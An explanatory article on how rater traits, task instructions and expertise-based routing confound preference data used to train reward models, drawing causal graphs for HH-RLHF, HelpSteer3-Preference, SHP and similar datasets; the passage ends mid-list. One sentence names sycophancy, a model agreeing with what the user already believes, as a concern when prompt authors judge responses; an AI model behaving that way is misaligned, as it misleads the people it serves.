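# Confounding in Preference Data When Raters Write Their Own Prompts or Are Assigned by Expertise

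## How preference data is collected and how a causal graph describes it

Preference data records people's choices between two responses that a language model produced for the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to improve the language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the techniques that turned text-predicting models into assistants such as ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, but leading laboratories still treat human choices as a competitive advantage.

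Raters, the people who choose between responses, differ in expertise, beliefs, goals and background. If these traits affect only their choices, a preference dataset is a kind of opinion poll. If the traits also affect which prompts each rater judges, a comparison between prompts is partly a comparison between raters, and we may not be able to tell from the data whether the prompts or the raters produced a given pattern.

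### From a prompt to a reward model

Suppose a pharmacist who works part-time as a rater types a prompt, X, asking whether two blood-pressure drugs interact. The language model samples two responses, Y1 and Y2. Y1 explains the mechanism and discusses doses, while Y2 gives a plain two-sentence warning and suggests asking a doctor. She picks Y1. Her choice is recorded as a label, L, which equals 1 when Y1 wins and 0 when Y2 wins. The dataset gains a row with the prompt, both responses and the label, but not necessarily any information about her.

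*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons in which the two responses come from different models and three to five raters judge each pair. Raters mark on a six-step scale how much better one response is, or reject both. The team then keeps the three ratings that agree most and drops the comparison if even those lie more than two points apart. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also discards some of the comparisons on which raters differ most. The high agreement in the finished dataset (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) is therefore weak evidence that the raters wanted the same things.

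To get from labels to a reward model, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(Y1 preferred) = σ(r(X, Y1) − r(X, Y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a response to a prompt, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the pharmacist's two responses score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose Y1 roughly 73 times in 100. It would predict 50 times in 100 if the scores were equal. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each row is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. The pharmacist chose Y1, so the penalty for her row is about 0.31. It would have been about 1.31 if she had chosen Y2.

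Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both leaves the 73 percent unchanged, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the same is true of adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt. A rater's enjoyment of every answer about pharmacology therefore does not affect the labels. The prompt still matters when it changes which qualities raters prefer. In the paper's example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so raters can rank the same two styles differently under the two kinds of prompt.

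The formula also has no term for the rater. It uses one function r for all raters, so when two raters disagree about the same pair, the fitted probability falls between their judgments, as if the disagreement were chance. Replacing Bradley-Terry with a better formula would not solve this problem. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they offer ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative way to train one. But a classifier fitted to the same labels would still learn from the same raters on the same prompts.

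Once trained, the reward model is used in place of the raters. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of several responses. In both cases, the scores now apply to prompts from anyone. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked how well such scores predict choices on comparisons held out of training. For a model trained on helpfulness data, the choices matched the formula's probabilities very closely. The researchers said the scores would also predict users' preferences, provided that the raters represented those users well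 and the responses resembled those in the training data.

### Writing, judging and assigning

The pharmacist wrote the prompt and judged the responses. The third job, deciding who judges which prompt's responses, was unnecessary because she judged the responses to her own prompt. A rater who wrote the prompt is called its author, and the prompt is called self-written. A rule that assigns prompts to raters, for instance by field of expertise, is called routing. There are four arrangements, which differ in how they divide the three jobs.

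| Arrangement | Who writes the prompt | Who judges | What ties the judge to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author judges | A rater | The same rater | The rater's own choice of subject |
| Another person judges at random | Someone else | Any rater in the pool | Chance alone |
| Routed expert judges | Someone else | A rater with a matching background | The routing rule |
| Expert writes and judges in their own field | An expert | The same expert | The expert's field and choice of subject |

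Bai and colleagues used the first arrangement: at each turn of a conversation, the worker wrote a message and then picked between two replies. The dataset of Wang and colleagues roughly mixes the second and third. Its prompts come from collections of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, so the raters wrote none of them. General prompts went to a general pool, science prompts to people with relevant degrees, programming prompts to people with experience as software engineers, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. The paper describes the several raters of each comparison as independent of one another, which is a weaker property than random assignment. If raters can skip tasks they find boring or confusing, chance alone does not determine which prompts they judge. An example of the fourth arrangement would be a company that hires physicians to write clinical questions and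 compare the answers.

Letting prompt authors judge the responses is practical because a conversation can continue in real time only if the person holding it picks the reply. Lambert notes that multi-turn collection becomes impractical otherwise. The same passage lists whether authors should judge as an open research question. The concern is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with what the user already believes. An author may reward a response for sharing the view that shaped the prompt.

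When Wang and colleagues routed prompts to different raters, the labels on general, science and programming prompts clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while the labels on prompts in other languages clustered around a tie. One company supplied the raters for the first three groups, and a different company supplied them for the fourth. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first company had trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments. They also suspected that the foreign-language prompts were easier, which would make the responses differ less in quality. Each kind of prompt went to only one company, so comparing the groups cannot show which explanation is right.

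### Causal graphs

A causal graph sets out rival explanations like these in a form that people can check. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for epidemiologists, Hernán and Robins (2024) take an arrow to mean a direct effect on at least one individual and a missing arrow to mean no direct effect on anyone. A missing arrow is therefore the stronger claim. The graph doesn't show how two causes combine. For example, it can have arrows from both expertise and response length to the label without showing whether experts like length more than other people do.

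Their everyday example has three nodes. Smoking makes people likelier to carry a lighter, and smoking causes lung cancer. Carrying a lighter does nothing to the lungs. The graph is

lighter ← smoking → lung cancer

In an invented population of 10,000 people, 2,000 smoke. Of the smokers, 80 percent carry a lighter, compared with 10 percent of the nonsmokers. Smokers have a 10 percent risk of cancer and nonsmokers 1 percent, whether or not they carry a lighter. Of the 2,400 people with lighters, 1,600 smoke and 168 (7 percent) get cancer. Of the 7,600 people without lighters, 112 (about 1.5 percent) get cancer. Lighters would therefore look dangerous to a researcher who recorded only lighters and cancer.

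Smoking is the confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. The route from lighter back to smoking and on to cancer is a backdoor path, which links the supposed cause to the outcome through an arrow that points into the supposed cause. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share the same value of it. The risk of cancer is 10 percent among smokers and 1 percent among nonsmokers, with or without a lighter. The false association disappears within each group because carrying a lighter predicted cancer only by indicating that someone smoked, and everyone in a group has the same smoking status.

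An intervention also removes the confounding. The researcher decides who carries a lighter, say by tossing a coin for each person and handing out or confiscating lighters accordingly. Smoking no longer affects who has one, so the arrow from smoking to lighter disappears, which removes the backdoor path. Each group now contains about 20 percent smokers and has a cancer risk of about 2.8 percent. The researcher did not need to measure smoking, or even to think of it, which is a major advantage of random assignment over conditioning, since conditioning works only on variables that somebody thought to record.

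Confounding can reverse a real association as well as create a false one. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) illustrates this with a 1986 study of kidney stones. Surgeons cleared 78.0 percent of stones with open surgery and 82.6 percent with a newer, less invasive procedure, which makes the newer procedure look better. When stone size is taken into account, open surgery looks better instead.

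| | Open surgery | Newer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones cleared | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Large stones cleared | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| All stones cleared | 78.0% | 82.6% |

Doctors tended to send patients with large stones, which are harder to clear, to open surgery. Of the 350 surgical patients, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the newer procedure. If both groups had had the same mix of stone sizes as all 700 patients combined, the rates in the table imply that surgery would have cleared the stones in about 83 percent of patients and the newer procedure in about 78 percent. The doctors were in effect routing patients, much as a data company routes prompts, so the raw totals partly reflected which patients received each treatment.

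That repair was possible only because both treatments had been tried on both sizes of stone, a condition called overlap. If every large stone had been treated with surgery, reweighting could not have recovered the newer procedure's success rate on large stones, because there would have been no cases to reweight. In preference data, overlap means that every kind of rater has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response.

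It would be a mistake to conclude that conditioning on more variables is always safer. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In another of the examples from Hernán and Robins, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets less prone to clump:

aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease

Aspirin works by reducing platelet clumping, so a researcher who conditions on clumping, by comparing only people with equally low levels of it, will find that those on aspirin do no better than the rest. The data alone may not show whether a variable is a mediator, as clumping is here, or a confounder. To draw the arrows in a causal graph, researchers have to know how the data arose, which for preference data means knowing the collection protocol.

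### The same traits on both sides of the comparison

Let A denote a rater's traits. When raters write their own prompts, A can affect X. It can also affect L, because people with different traits like different responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive highly technical answers, and also tend to prefer such answers. Expertise is then a confounder, like smoking in the lighter example, and creates the backdoor path X ← A → L. The prompt is also a mediator, because expertise affects what the expert asks, which in turn affects the responses the model generates.

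Suppose, with invented figures again, that 80 percent of experts and 30 percent of everyone else prefer the technical answer to a certain niche question, and that experts write nine in ten such questions. The labels will then favour the technical answer 75 percent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model will score it about 1.1 points above the plain one. If one in ten members of the general public is an expert, only 35 percent of the public would prefer the technical answer to the same question, and the correct score difference is about −0.6. The reward model therefore ranks the two answers in the wrong order for that public. More data from the same protocol would make its estimate more precise but would not correct the order.

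Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the arrow from A to X, so the mix of raters no longer changes from one kind of prompt to the next. The arrow from A to L stays because experts and laypeople still disagree, and the average still depends on who is in the pool. If prompts aren't randomly assigned and A isn't recorded, a dataset can show the same 75 percent either because technical answers suit niche questions whoever is asking or because niche questions attract people who like technical answers.

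## Drawing the graph when raters write their own prompts

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, using prompts the raters wrote themselves. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 200 models trained on it. Anthropic described the collection in enough detail for us to decide, for each pair of variables, whether the causal graph needs an arrow between them.

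### The HH-RLHF protocol

The rater who wrote each message also picked between two responses to it, and the conversation continued with the chosen one. The two responses could come from the same model or from different models. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Raters had instructions for two tasks. In the first, they were to ask for help with anything the model could do in text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and choose the more helpful and honest response. In the second, they were to provoke harmful behaviour and choose the more harmful response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this harm task at length. For training, Anthropic reversed the choices from the harm task so that the reward model learned to give the more harmful response the lower score. In both tasks, the researchers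 mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Most of the data came from workers on MTurk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. Early in the project, the researchers noticed that roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. They read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They did not select raters for the quality of their labels. The researchers later made their own choices on about 320 comparisons and agreed with the raters about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

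Raters could also influence which instruction they worked under. The team warned them that the harm task could be upsetting and frequently invited them to stop and do the helpful task instead. About 30 selected raters regularly received high-priority work. A second, less selected group received mainly harm tasks.

### Arrows from the rater

The arrow from rater traits to the prompt, A → X, is the easiest to justify, because the rater decides what to write about. In the harm task, Ganguli and colleagues encouraged people to pick topics within their own risk tolerance, so risk tolerance partly determined how extreme the prompts were. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the resulting prompts ranged from alphabet soup to violent crime, and attributed the range to differences between raters. They had to infer this from the prompts, since the released comparisons don't identify who wrote them.

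Raters' expertise can also affect which prompts are missing from the data. The models' training data included some Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models produce malicious programs. They thought raters might have tried this if more of them had been domain experts. A few people can also strongly influence which prompts get written. About 50 of the roughly 300 raters in the harm task produced about 80 percent of the attacks.

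The 63 percent agreement between researchers and raters is not enough to establish the arrow from traits to the label, A → L, because their disagreements could reflect either different tastes or careless clicking. Carelessness may explain some of them, since the largest reward model, which was trained on the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. We would expect this if training had averaged out some random errors.

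A follow-up experiment by Ganguli and colleagues gives better evidence. They took 1,000 conversations from the harm task and asked three other people to rate how successful each attack had been, which its author had already rated. Agreement among all four was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, or 0.49 after the researchers reduced the five possible ratings to success and failure. Leaving out the author raised agreement modestly, to at most 0.55. Authors seem to have judged their own attacks a little differently from outsiders. However, the reviewers all came from Upwork and most of the authors came from MTurk, so the difference might be due to the two pools. The participants also rated whole conversations, whereas a preference label compares two responses.

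A rater's knowledge and habits can also affect which response they choose. A person without training in chemistry may not be able to tell whether the model's instructions for making a drug would work, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the people who asked such questions could judge the answers. In the helpful task, raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A rater who habitually checks links would presumably have chosen differently.

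With both arrows in place, the graph contains the backdoor path X ← A → L. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic relied on a similar assumption when choosing which raters to keep. They kept the good writers because they conjectured that people who write well also judge responses well, which would mean that one trait affects both prompts and labels. They later had raters review each other's conversations and found that how well someone reviewed was a poor guide to how well that person wrote. This is evidence against using writing to predict good judgment, at least if agreement with other raters measures judgment. It is only weak evidence against confounding, which requires only that something about the author affects both what they ask and what they like. For example, people who write elaborate prompts might enjoy elaborate answers without being better judges of them.

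Raters are influenced by their working conditions as well as their traits, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can systematically change what raters reward. MTurk paid per task, which encouraged fast conversations, and some raters in the harm task reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter. If hurrying also made them skim the responses, working conditions would affect both X and L. An auditor who knew every rater's background would still miss this path, because the same person may hurry one day and take their time the next.

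### Arrows from the prompt, the responses and the instruction

The language model generates both responses from the prompt, which gives X → Y1 and X → Y2. The rater then reads and compares them, which gives Y1 → L and Y2 → L. Both arrows into L are needed because the label depends on how the two responses compare. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the responses that the dataset marks as the less harmful of a pair, and judged about 44 percent of them harmful. Those responses were marked less harmful only because the other response in the pair was worse.

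An arrow also runs directly from the prompt to the label, X → L. According to the instructions for the helpful task, a person who describes a difficult personal situation may want empathy, whereas someone with a practical request wants a concise answer. The same sympathetic opening can therefore win after one prompt and lose after another. Prompts also affect how predictable the labels are. Bai and colleagues found that choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, and that raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement from other raters. An auditor who used agreement to find bad raters would have penalised these people for their choice of subject.

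The task instruction needs its own node because it affects both the prompt and the label. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic, the two halves of the dataset shared only one topic, which consisted of generic words such as "human" and "assistant". People seeking help asked about cooking, history and holidays, while people provoking harm asked about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. Accuracy would have been close to chance if the two tasks had merely been unrelated, so the two instructions must often have led to opposite labels.

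Finally, a rater's traits affect which instruction they work under. Squeamish people can leave the harm task, and the general group, which was less selected, mostly did harm tasks. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. In an anonymous survey, 18 of 115 people in the general group were 55 or older, compared with none of the 28 selected raters who replied.

For the first turn of a conversation, the graph is:

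- A → X, A → L, A → instruction
- instruction → X, instruction → L
- X → Y1, X → Y2, X → L
- Y1 → L, Y2 → L

We can block every backdoor path that runs through the instruction by analysing the helpful and harm tasks separately, but the path X ← A → L remains open within each task. To close it by conditioning, we would need a record of A, which the public data doesn't include. According to Anthropic's notes on the dataset, each row of the preference files contains only two texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". A separate file of harm-task conversations gives each author an arbitrary number and records whether they came from Upwork. An auditor can use it to group the conversations by author, but it contains whole transcripts rather than comparisons. Nobody can link the demographic survey to either file.

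### Why the first response depends on the rater only through the prompt

The graph has no arrow from A to Y1 or Y2 because, at the first turn, the language model receives the text of the prompt and nothing else about its author. A nurse who mentions being a nurse may get a more technical answer, but then her profession is part of X. If a retired teacher typed the same words, the model would sample responses from the same distribution. The responses are therefore independent of the rater's traits, conditional on the prompt.

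This tells us what the labels measure. Within one task, the probability that Y1 wins is

P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2) = Σ P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, A) × P(A | X)

where the sum runs over the kinds of rater. The first factor is how often each kind of rater would choose Y1. The second is that kind's share among the people who write the prompt X. The formula needs only the shares given the prompt because, at the first turn, the responses carry no further information about who wrote it.

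In the earlier niche-question example, weighting raters by their shares among the question's authors gave 75 percent, while using their shares among the public gave 35 percent. So a reward model trained on self-written prompts can accurately predict what the authors of each kind of prompt prefer and still mislead a developer who wants to know what the public prefers.

Real prompts are long enough that few appear twice, so a reward model has to pool similar ones. The same formula applies to kinds of prompt, although two prompts of the same kind may lead to rather different responses.

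### When the response depends on the rater in other ways

#### Earlier choices become part of later prompts

In a conversation, the prompt is everything said so far, including the model's earlier responses. The rater picked those responses, which adds an arrow from each label to the next prompt and creates a new backdoor path:

current prompt ← earlier label ← A → current label

This path does not require raters to write anything. Suppose a company assigns opening prompts at random and supplies a neutral follow-up question. Half the raters are experts, who choose technical responses 80 percent of the time, and the rest choose them 30 percent of the time. At the first turn, technical responses win 55 percent of comparisons. By the second turn, 73 percent of the raters whose conversation contains a technical response are experts, compared with 22 percent of those whose conversation contains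 a plain one. If raters then choose between a technical and a plain response at the same rates as before, the technical one will win 66 percent of the time after a technical response and 41 percent after a plain one.

No rater in this example cares about consistency, but an analyst might conclude from these figures that people want a model to keep the style it started with. An HH-RLHF conversation has about four comparisons, so roughly three in four comparisons come after an earlier choice by the same person. To remove the path, a company would have to randomly choose which response continues the conversation and have someone other than the rater write the follow-up messages.

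In the harm task, the conversation continued with the more harmful response, which training later treated as the rejected one. Harm conversations therefore tended to get worse from turn to turn, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. Bai and colleagues believed this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue with the better response. The reward model's training data included many conversations that had already gone wrong, but few in which a model had refused at the start and the user kept pushing.

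#### The system remembers the user

Many assistants now store facts about their users and use them in later conversations, so the response depends on A even if the prompt doesn't mention it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, a model wrote one response with access to nine items from the person's profile and another without them. The profiles covered rater traits such as age, occupation and tastes.

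When the model had instructions to use the memories where they were relevant, participants preferred the personalised response in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the other response in 41.9 percent, and judged the rest about the same. Personalisation therefore gave them no clear benefit, but the graph still needs an arrow from traits to responses. This arrow creates the path Y1 ← A → L, and the weights in the formula now depend on the responses as well as on the prompt. For example, an assistant might know that a user is a pharmacist and explain a drug's mechanism to her unasked. If she prefers that answer to a plain warning, the label is evidence about what pharmacists want, but a dataset without the memories would show only that someone preferred the mechanism to the warning in reply to an ordinary question.

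If a trait affects the response only through the retrieved memories, recording the text of those memories and giving it to the reward model blocks this path. The experiment's reward model does take the memories as an input, but this doesn't remove the path through the self-written prompt.

#### Different tasks use different models

Anthropic improved its models during the project but used them unevenly across the two tasks. Rejection sampling, mostly best-of-16, supplied 52,000 comparisons for the helpful task and only 2,000 for the harm task.

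| Source of the responses | Helpful task | Harm task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The initial models thus account for about 95 percent of the harm comparisons and 37 percent of the helpful ones. That adds a route from the instruction to the responses that does not pass through the prompt:

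instruction → choice of model → Y1, Y2

If the later models wrote in a more polished style, nearly all the data on polished responses would come from people looking for help. A reward model trained on the combined data would then have little evidence about whether polish makes a harmful answer better or worse. Separating the tasks also blocks this path, but it doesn't add the missing comparisons.

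The choice of model might also depend on the rater. Ganguli and colleagues avoided this in the harm task by assigning people to models at random. But over the whole project, the pool of raters changed while the models were improving, so later raters tended to see later models. Rejection sampling creates a subtler link, because the reward model that ranked the responses had learned from earlier labels, many of them by the same small group of prolific raters. As a result, people were increasingly choosing between responses that suited their own past choices. It's unclear how much this matters, because the reward model was trained on everyone's labels together.

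The most direct exception came in the last phase, when raters from Upwork could rewrite one of the responses, and the dataset would then record their version as the winner over the original. A rater who did this in effect both wrote Y1 and determined L. Rewrites affected less than 10 percent of the data from that phase.

### Two published graphs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply a causal graph to HH-RLHF, as do Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Each graph has one confounder that affects both the prompt and the label, but the confounder is different in each.

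Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the rater's context as the confounder. This context can be a trait, such as medical expertise, or an objective, such as testing for harm. Between the texts and the label, they also place an unobserved score for how much the rater likes each response. Le and colleagues, who use their graph to modify a training method, treat the task instruction as the confounder in HH-RLHF. They also draw a graph for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), in which the confounder is the subreddit, one of the topical forums that make up Reddit.

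Le and colleagues describe the data first by listing how to sample each variable from the others and then by drawing the graph, but the two descriptions do not match.

| | Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Le and colleagues: sampling definition | Le and colleagues: HH-RLHF graph | Le and colleagues: SHP graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Rater's context or objective | Instruction or subreddit | Instruction | Subreddit |
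| Confounder → X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder → Y1, Y2 | Only through X | Yes | Only through X | Yes |
| Confounder → L | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X → L | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the sampling definition, the responses depend on both the prompt and the confounder, but the HH-RLHF graph omits the arrow from the confounder to the responses. Le and colleagues justify this dependence in their text by saying that different tasks elicit different behaviour from the model. But a model responds differently to requests for a poem and for hacking advice because the prompts differ, and the path instruction → X → Y1 already covers that. The uneven use of rejection sampling would have been a better reason to include the arrow. Their graph is therefore correct for the comparisons that used the initial models but not for the dataset as a whole.

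The missing arrow from X to L is harder to defend. Without it, the prompt can affect the label only by changing which responses the model writes. This implies that a rater comparing two particular answers about blood-pressure drugs would make the same choice even if the prompt had asked for a poem. The omission doesn't invalidate the formula that Le and colleagues derive, because the formula conditions on the prompt and would be the same with the arrow. But a reader who takes the graph literally could wrongly conclude that a reward model doesn't need the prompt.

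Le and colleagues also write that raters in the harm task favoured the safer response, but Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmful one. This makes little difference for a single comparison, since reversing the choice shows which response the rater thought safer. It matters for the multi-turn graph because we need to know which response the next prompt contains.

#### How SHP differs

SHP contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits. A Reddit user writes a post, other users comment on it, and the label records which of two comments the community's votes favoured. In an example on the dataset page from Stanford University's NLP group, someone on a cooking forum wants a faster way than tweezers to take apart ten pounds of raspberries. One comment scored 340 and another, posted two seconds earlier, scored 166. The timing matters because a comment that has been up longer has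 had more chance to collect votes.

The person who posted about the raspberries did not decide the label, so this is not a self-written prompt in the sense used here. SHP resembles HH-RLHF at the level of the group, because people who like cooking both ask the questions and vote on the answers. They also write the answers, so the SHP graph needs an arrow from the subreddit to the responses. A subreddit can have its own rules and customs, but much of its influence on the votes comes from who joins it. The subreddit is therefore partly a proxy for the traits of its anonymous voters.

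### Why an instruction is not a trait

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with two groups of people, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness, which makes the objective look like a trait of the person. In HH-RLHF, the objective came from the instruction, and the same rater could try to provoke the model in the morning and ask it for a recipe in the afternoon. An instruction and a trait can occupy the same position in a graph, with arrows into both X and L, and the algebra is the same for both, but they require different decisions.

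An average over instructions means something different from an average over groups of raters. Suppose a prompt asks how to pick a lock, and one response explains it while the other refuses. When told to pick the more helpful response, 70 percent of raters choose the explanation, but only 5 percent choose it when told to pick the less harmful one. Le and colleagues give each instruction equal weight, which in this invented example would yield 37.5 percent. If the two figures had come from experts and laypeople, the average would predict how often a population with equal numbers of each would choose the explanation. The average over instructions doesn't predict anyone's choice, because no rater answered a question that combined the two. Weighting the instructions equally is a decision about how to trade helpfulness against safety. A developer may want to make that decision, but causal inference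 can't determine whether the weights are right.

Adjusting for the instruction may not remove all the confounding. Le and colleagues assume they have observed every confounder, and they acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if important ones are missing. HH-RLHF does not include rater traits. A doctor and a student who are both instructed to seek help still ask different questions and may prefer different answers.

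An instruction is much easier to change than a rater's expertise. In HH-RLHF, the instruction completely determines which half of the dataset a prompt belongs to, so there is no overlap. Nobody judged the recipe questions for harm or the hacking questions for helpfulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had to use synthetic labels for these combinations in their simulation. A developer with a budget could instead have the same raters judge the existing responses under the other instruction. Filling the equivalent gap for expertise means recruiting different people, because a new instruction doesn't give a layperson a cardiologist's knowledge.

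### Other datasets with self-written prompts

Meta used a similar protocol for Llama 2, an open-weight language model from 2023, asking raters to write a prompt and then choose between two responses. Participants in PRISM, a dataset that includes detailed surveys of them, also wrote their own prompts. The basic graph applies to both, but its details depend on facts that developers often leave out. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for six families of models, including Llama, Claude and GPT. The documentation was mostly clear about how raters recorded their preferences, but it contained much less about how companies chose and trained the raters, what backgrounds the raters had, and where the prompts came from. Drawing the arrows out of A requires that information.

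## Drawing the graph when raters are assigned by expertise

When a company sends medical prompts to doctors and programming prompts to software engineers, the raters don't choose the subject, but prompts and rater traits are still correlated because the company matched them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw one graph for self-written prompts and another for randomly assigned ones, but assignment by expertise fits neither. Its graph depends on whether the company first chose the subject domain (D), the prompt or the rater. The other arrows are the same as before, with the prompt affecting the responses and both affecting the label.

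### The domain comes first

Suppose a company decides to collect data on cardiology and tax law. It commissions questions in each field and hires cardiologists and tax lawyers to judge the answers. The domain then determines both the prompt and the rater's traits:

X ← D → A → L

This is a backdoor path, and the domain is the confounder. If raters prefer cautious answers to the heart questions and confident answers to the tax questions, the reason could be the questions or the raters' professions.

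Comparing cardiology questions only with one another closes the path, as long as the company assigns raters at random within each domain. A given cardiologist is then equally likely to receive any cardiology question. This condition is easy to violate when domains are broad. If D records only "medicine" and a coordinator sends heart questions to cardiologists and skin questions to dermatologists, specialty still links the prompt to the rater within the domain.

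To build the benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI first picked 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled results, some by AI models and some by people. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, a comparison took over an hour on average, and graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. GDPval measures what models can do, but a company could collect training labels in the same way.

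Its graph needs a separate node, W, for the traits of the person who wrote the task:

- D → W → X
- D → A → L

With self-written prompts, the writer's personal tastes affect the label directly. Here the grader is a different person, so the writer's tastes can affect the label only through the task and, when one of the two results is a professional's own work, through the response. Within an occupation, neither route creates a backdoor path if graders are assigned to tasks at random.

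### The prompt comes first

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the existing ChatGPT prompts that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used fell into four categories: General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), Code and Multilingual. The category decided which pool judged the responses:

X → D → A → L

Here D is a property of the text, and nothing about the rater affects the prompt, so there is no backdoor path through A. Rater traits are a mediator, because changing the text can change who reads the answers, which can change the label.

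Suppose a prompt asking what a family should discuss with a doctor about lung cancer goes to general raters, and 30 percent of them prefer the more technical of two answers. If the same prompt names a genetic mutation, it goes to oncologists, and 80 percent of them prefer the technical answer. Naming the mutation therefore raises the share by 50 percentage points, which is the correct figure for predicting what this labelling system will record. But suppose 40 percent of general raters would have preferred the technical answer if they had seen the prompt that names the mutation. Then naming the mutation adds only 10 points among general raters, and the other 40 come from replacing them with oncologists.

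An analyst who adjusts for rater traits is estimating the smaller of these effects instead of the first, and should say so. The smaller effect is usually closer to what a developer needs, since mentioning a mutation doesn't make a user an oncologist.

We can't tell from the finished dataset whether the domain or the prompt came first, because X ← D → A → L and X → D → A → L predict the same pattern of associations, and conditioning on D blocks the path in both. If the domain came first, a comparison within a domain can recover the whole effect of the prompt, but if the prompt came first, the same comparison leaves out any effect the prompt has by changing which rater is assigned.

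The category in HelpSteer3-Preference affected the instructions as well as the choice of vendor, so the full graph also includes D → instruction → L. Raters in the Code pool had to consider whether programs had enough comments and followed established styles, and raters in the Multilingual pool had to penalise answers in the wrong language.

The pools also differed in ways unrelated to the qualifications Wang and colleagues wanted. About 57 percent of the General pool was in the United States, compared with 25 percent of the Code pool, which had another 20 percent in India and 15 percent in Egypt. If the Code pool preferred longer explanations, we couldn't attribute that to programming experience. The bar for expertise was also not especially high. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on written feedback, gives undergraduate degrees in related fields as an example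 of the required qualifications.

The responses also affected which comparisons entered the dataset. Raters outside the Code pool had to skip a task if either response contained non-trivial code, so an ordinary question could be excluded because one model answered it with a program. The dataset does avoid a problem in HH-RLHF, because no rater's earlier choice became part of a later prompt. Models wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and raters judged only the last one.

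### Raters choose their prompts

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic scores for AI-written research reports match experts' judgments. In one part of the study, four computer scientists marked each question on an existing list as within, near or outside their expertise. Each then judged reports on five questions, taken from within their expertise where possible.

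None of them had written the questions, but their traits affected which ones they judged. The graph therefore contains the same backdoor path as the graph for self-written prompts:

X ← A → L

Conditioning on the domain isn't enough to close the path. Two experts on language models may pick different questions because one is more confident, and the confident one may also be harder on vague answers. Still, assignment by expertise is easier to audit than having raters write their own prompts. The experts sorted the whole list, so the researchers could see which questions each expert would have turned down and could have asked someone else to judge those questions.

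A platform that routes prompts but lets raters skip them combines this path with whatever path the routing rule creates.

### Experts write and judge in their own field

SciArena is a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. Two randomly chosen models answer from the same set of retrieved papers, and the researcher votes for the better answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, report 20,832 votes. The 102 researchers in the first phase came from four broad disciplines, and each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers. If they mostly asked about their own fields, as seems likely, the graph is:

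- D → A
- A → X, A → L

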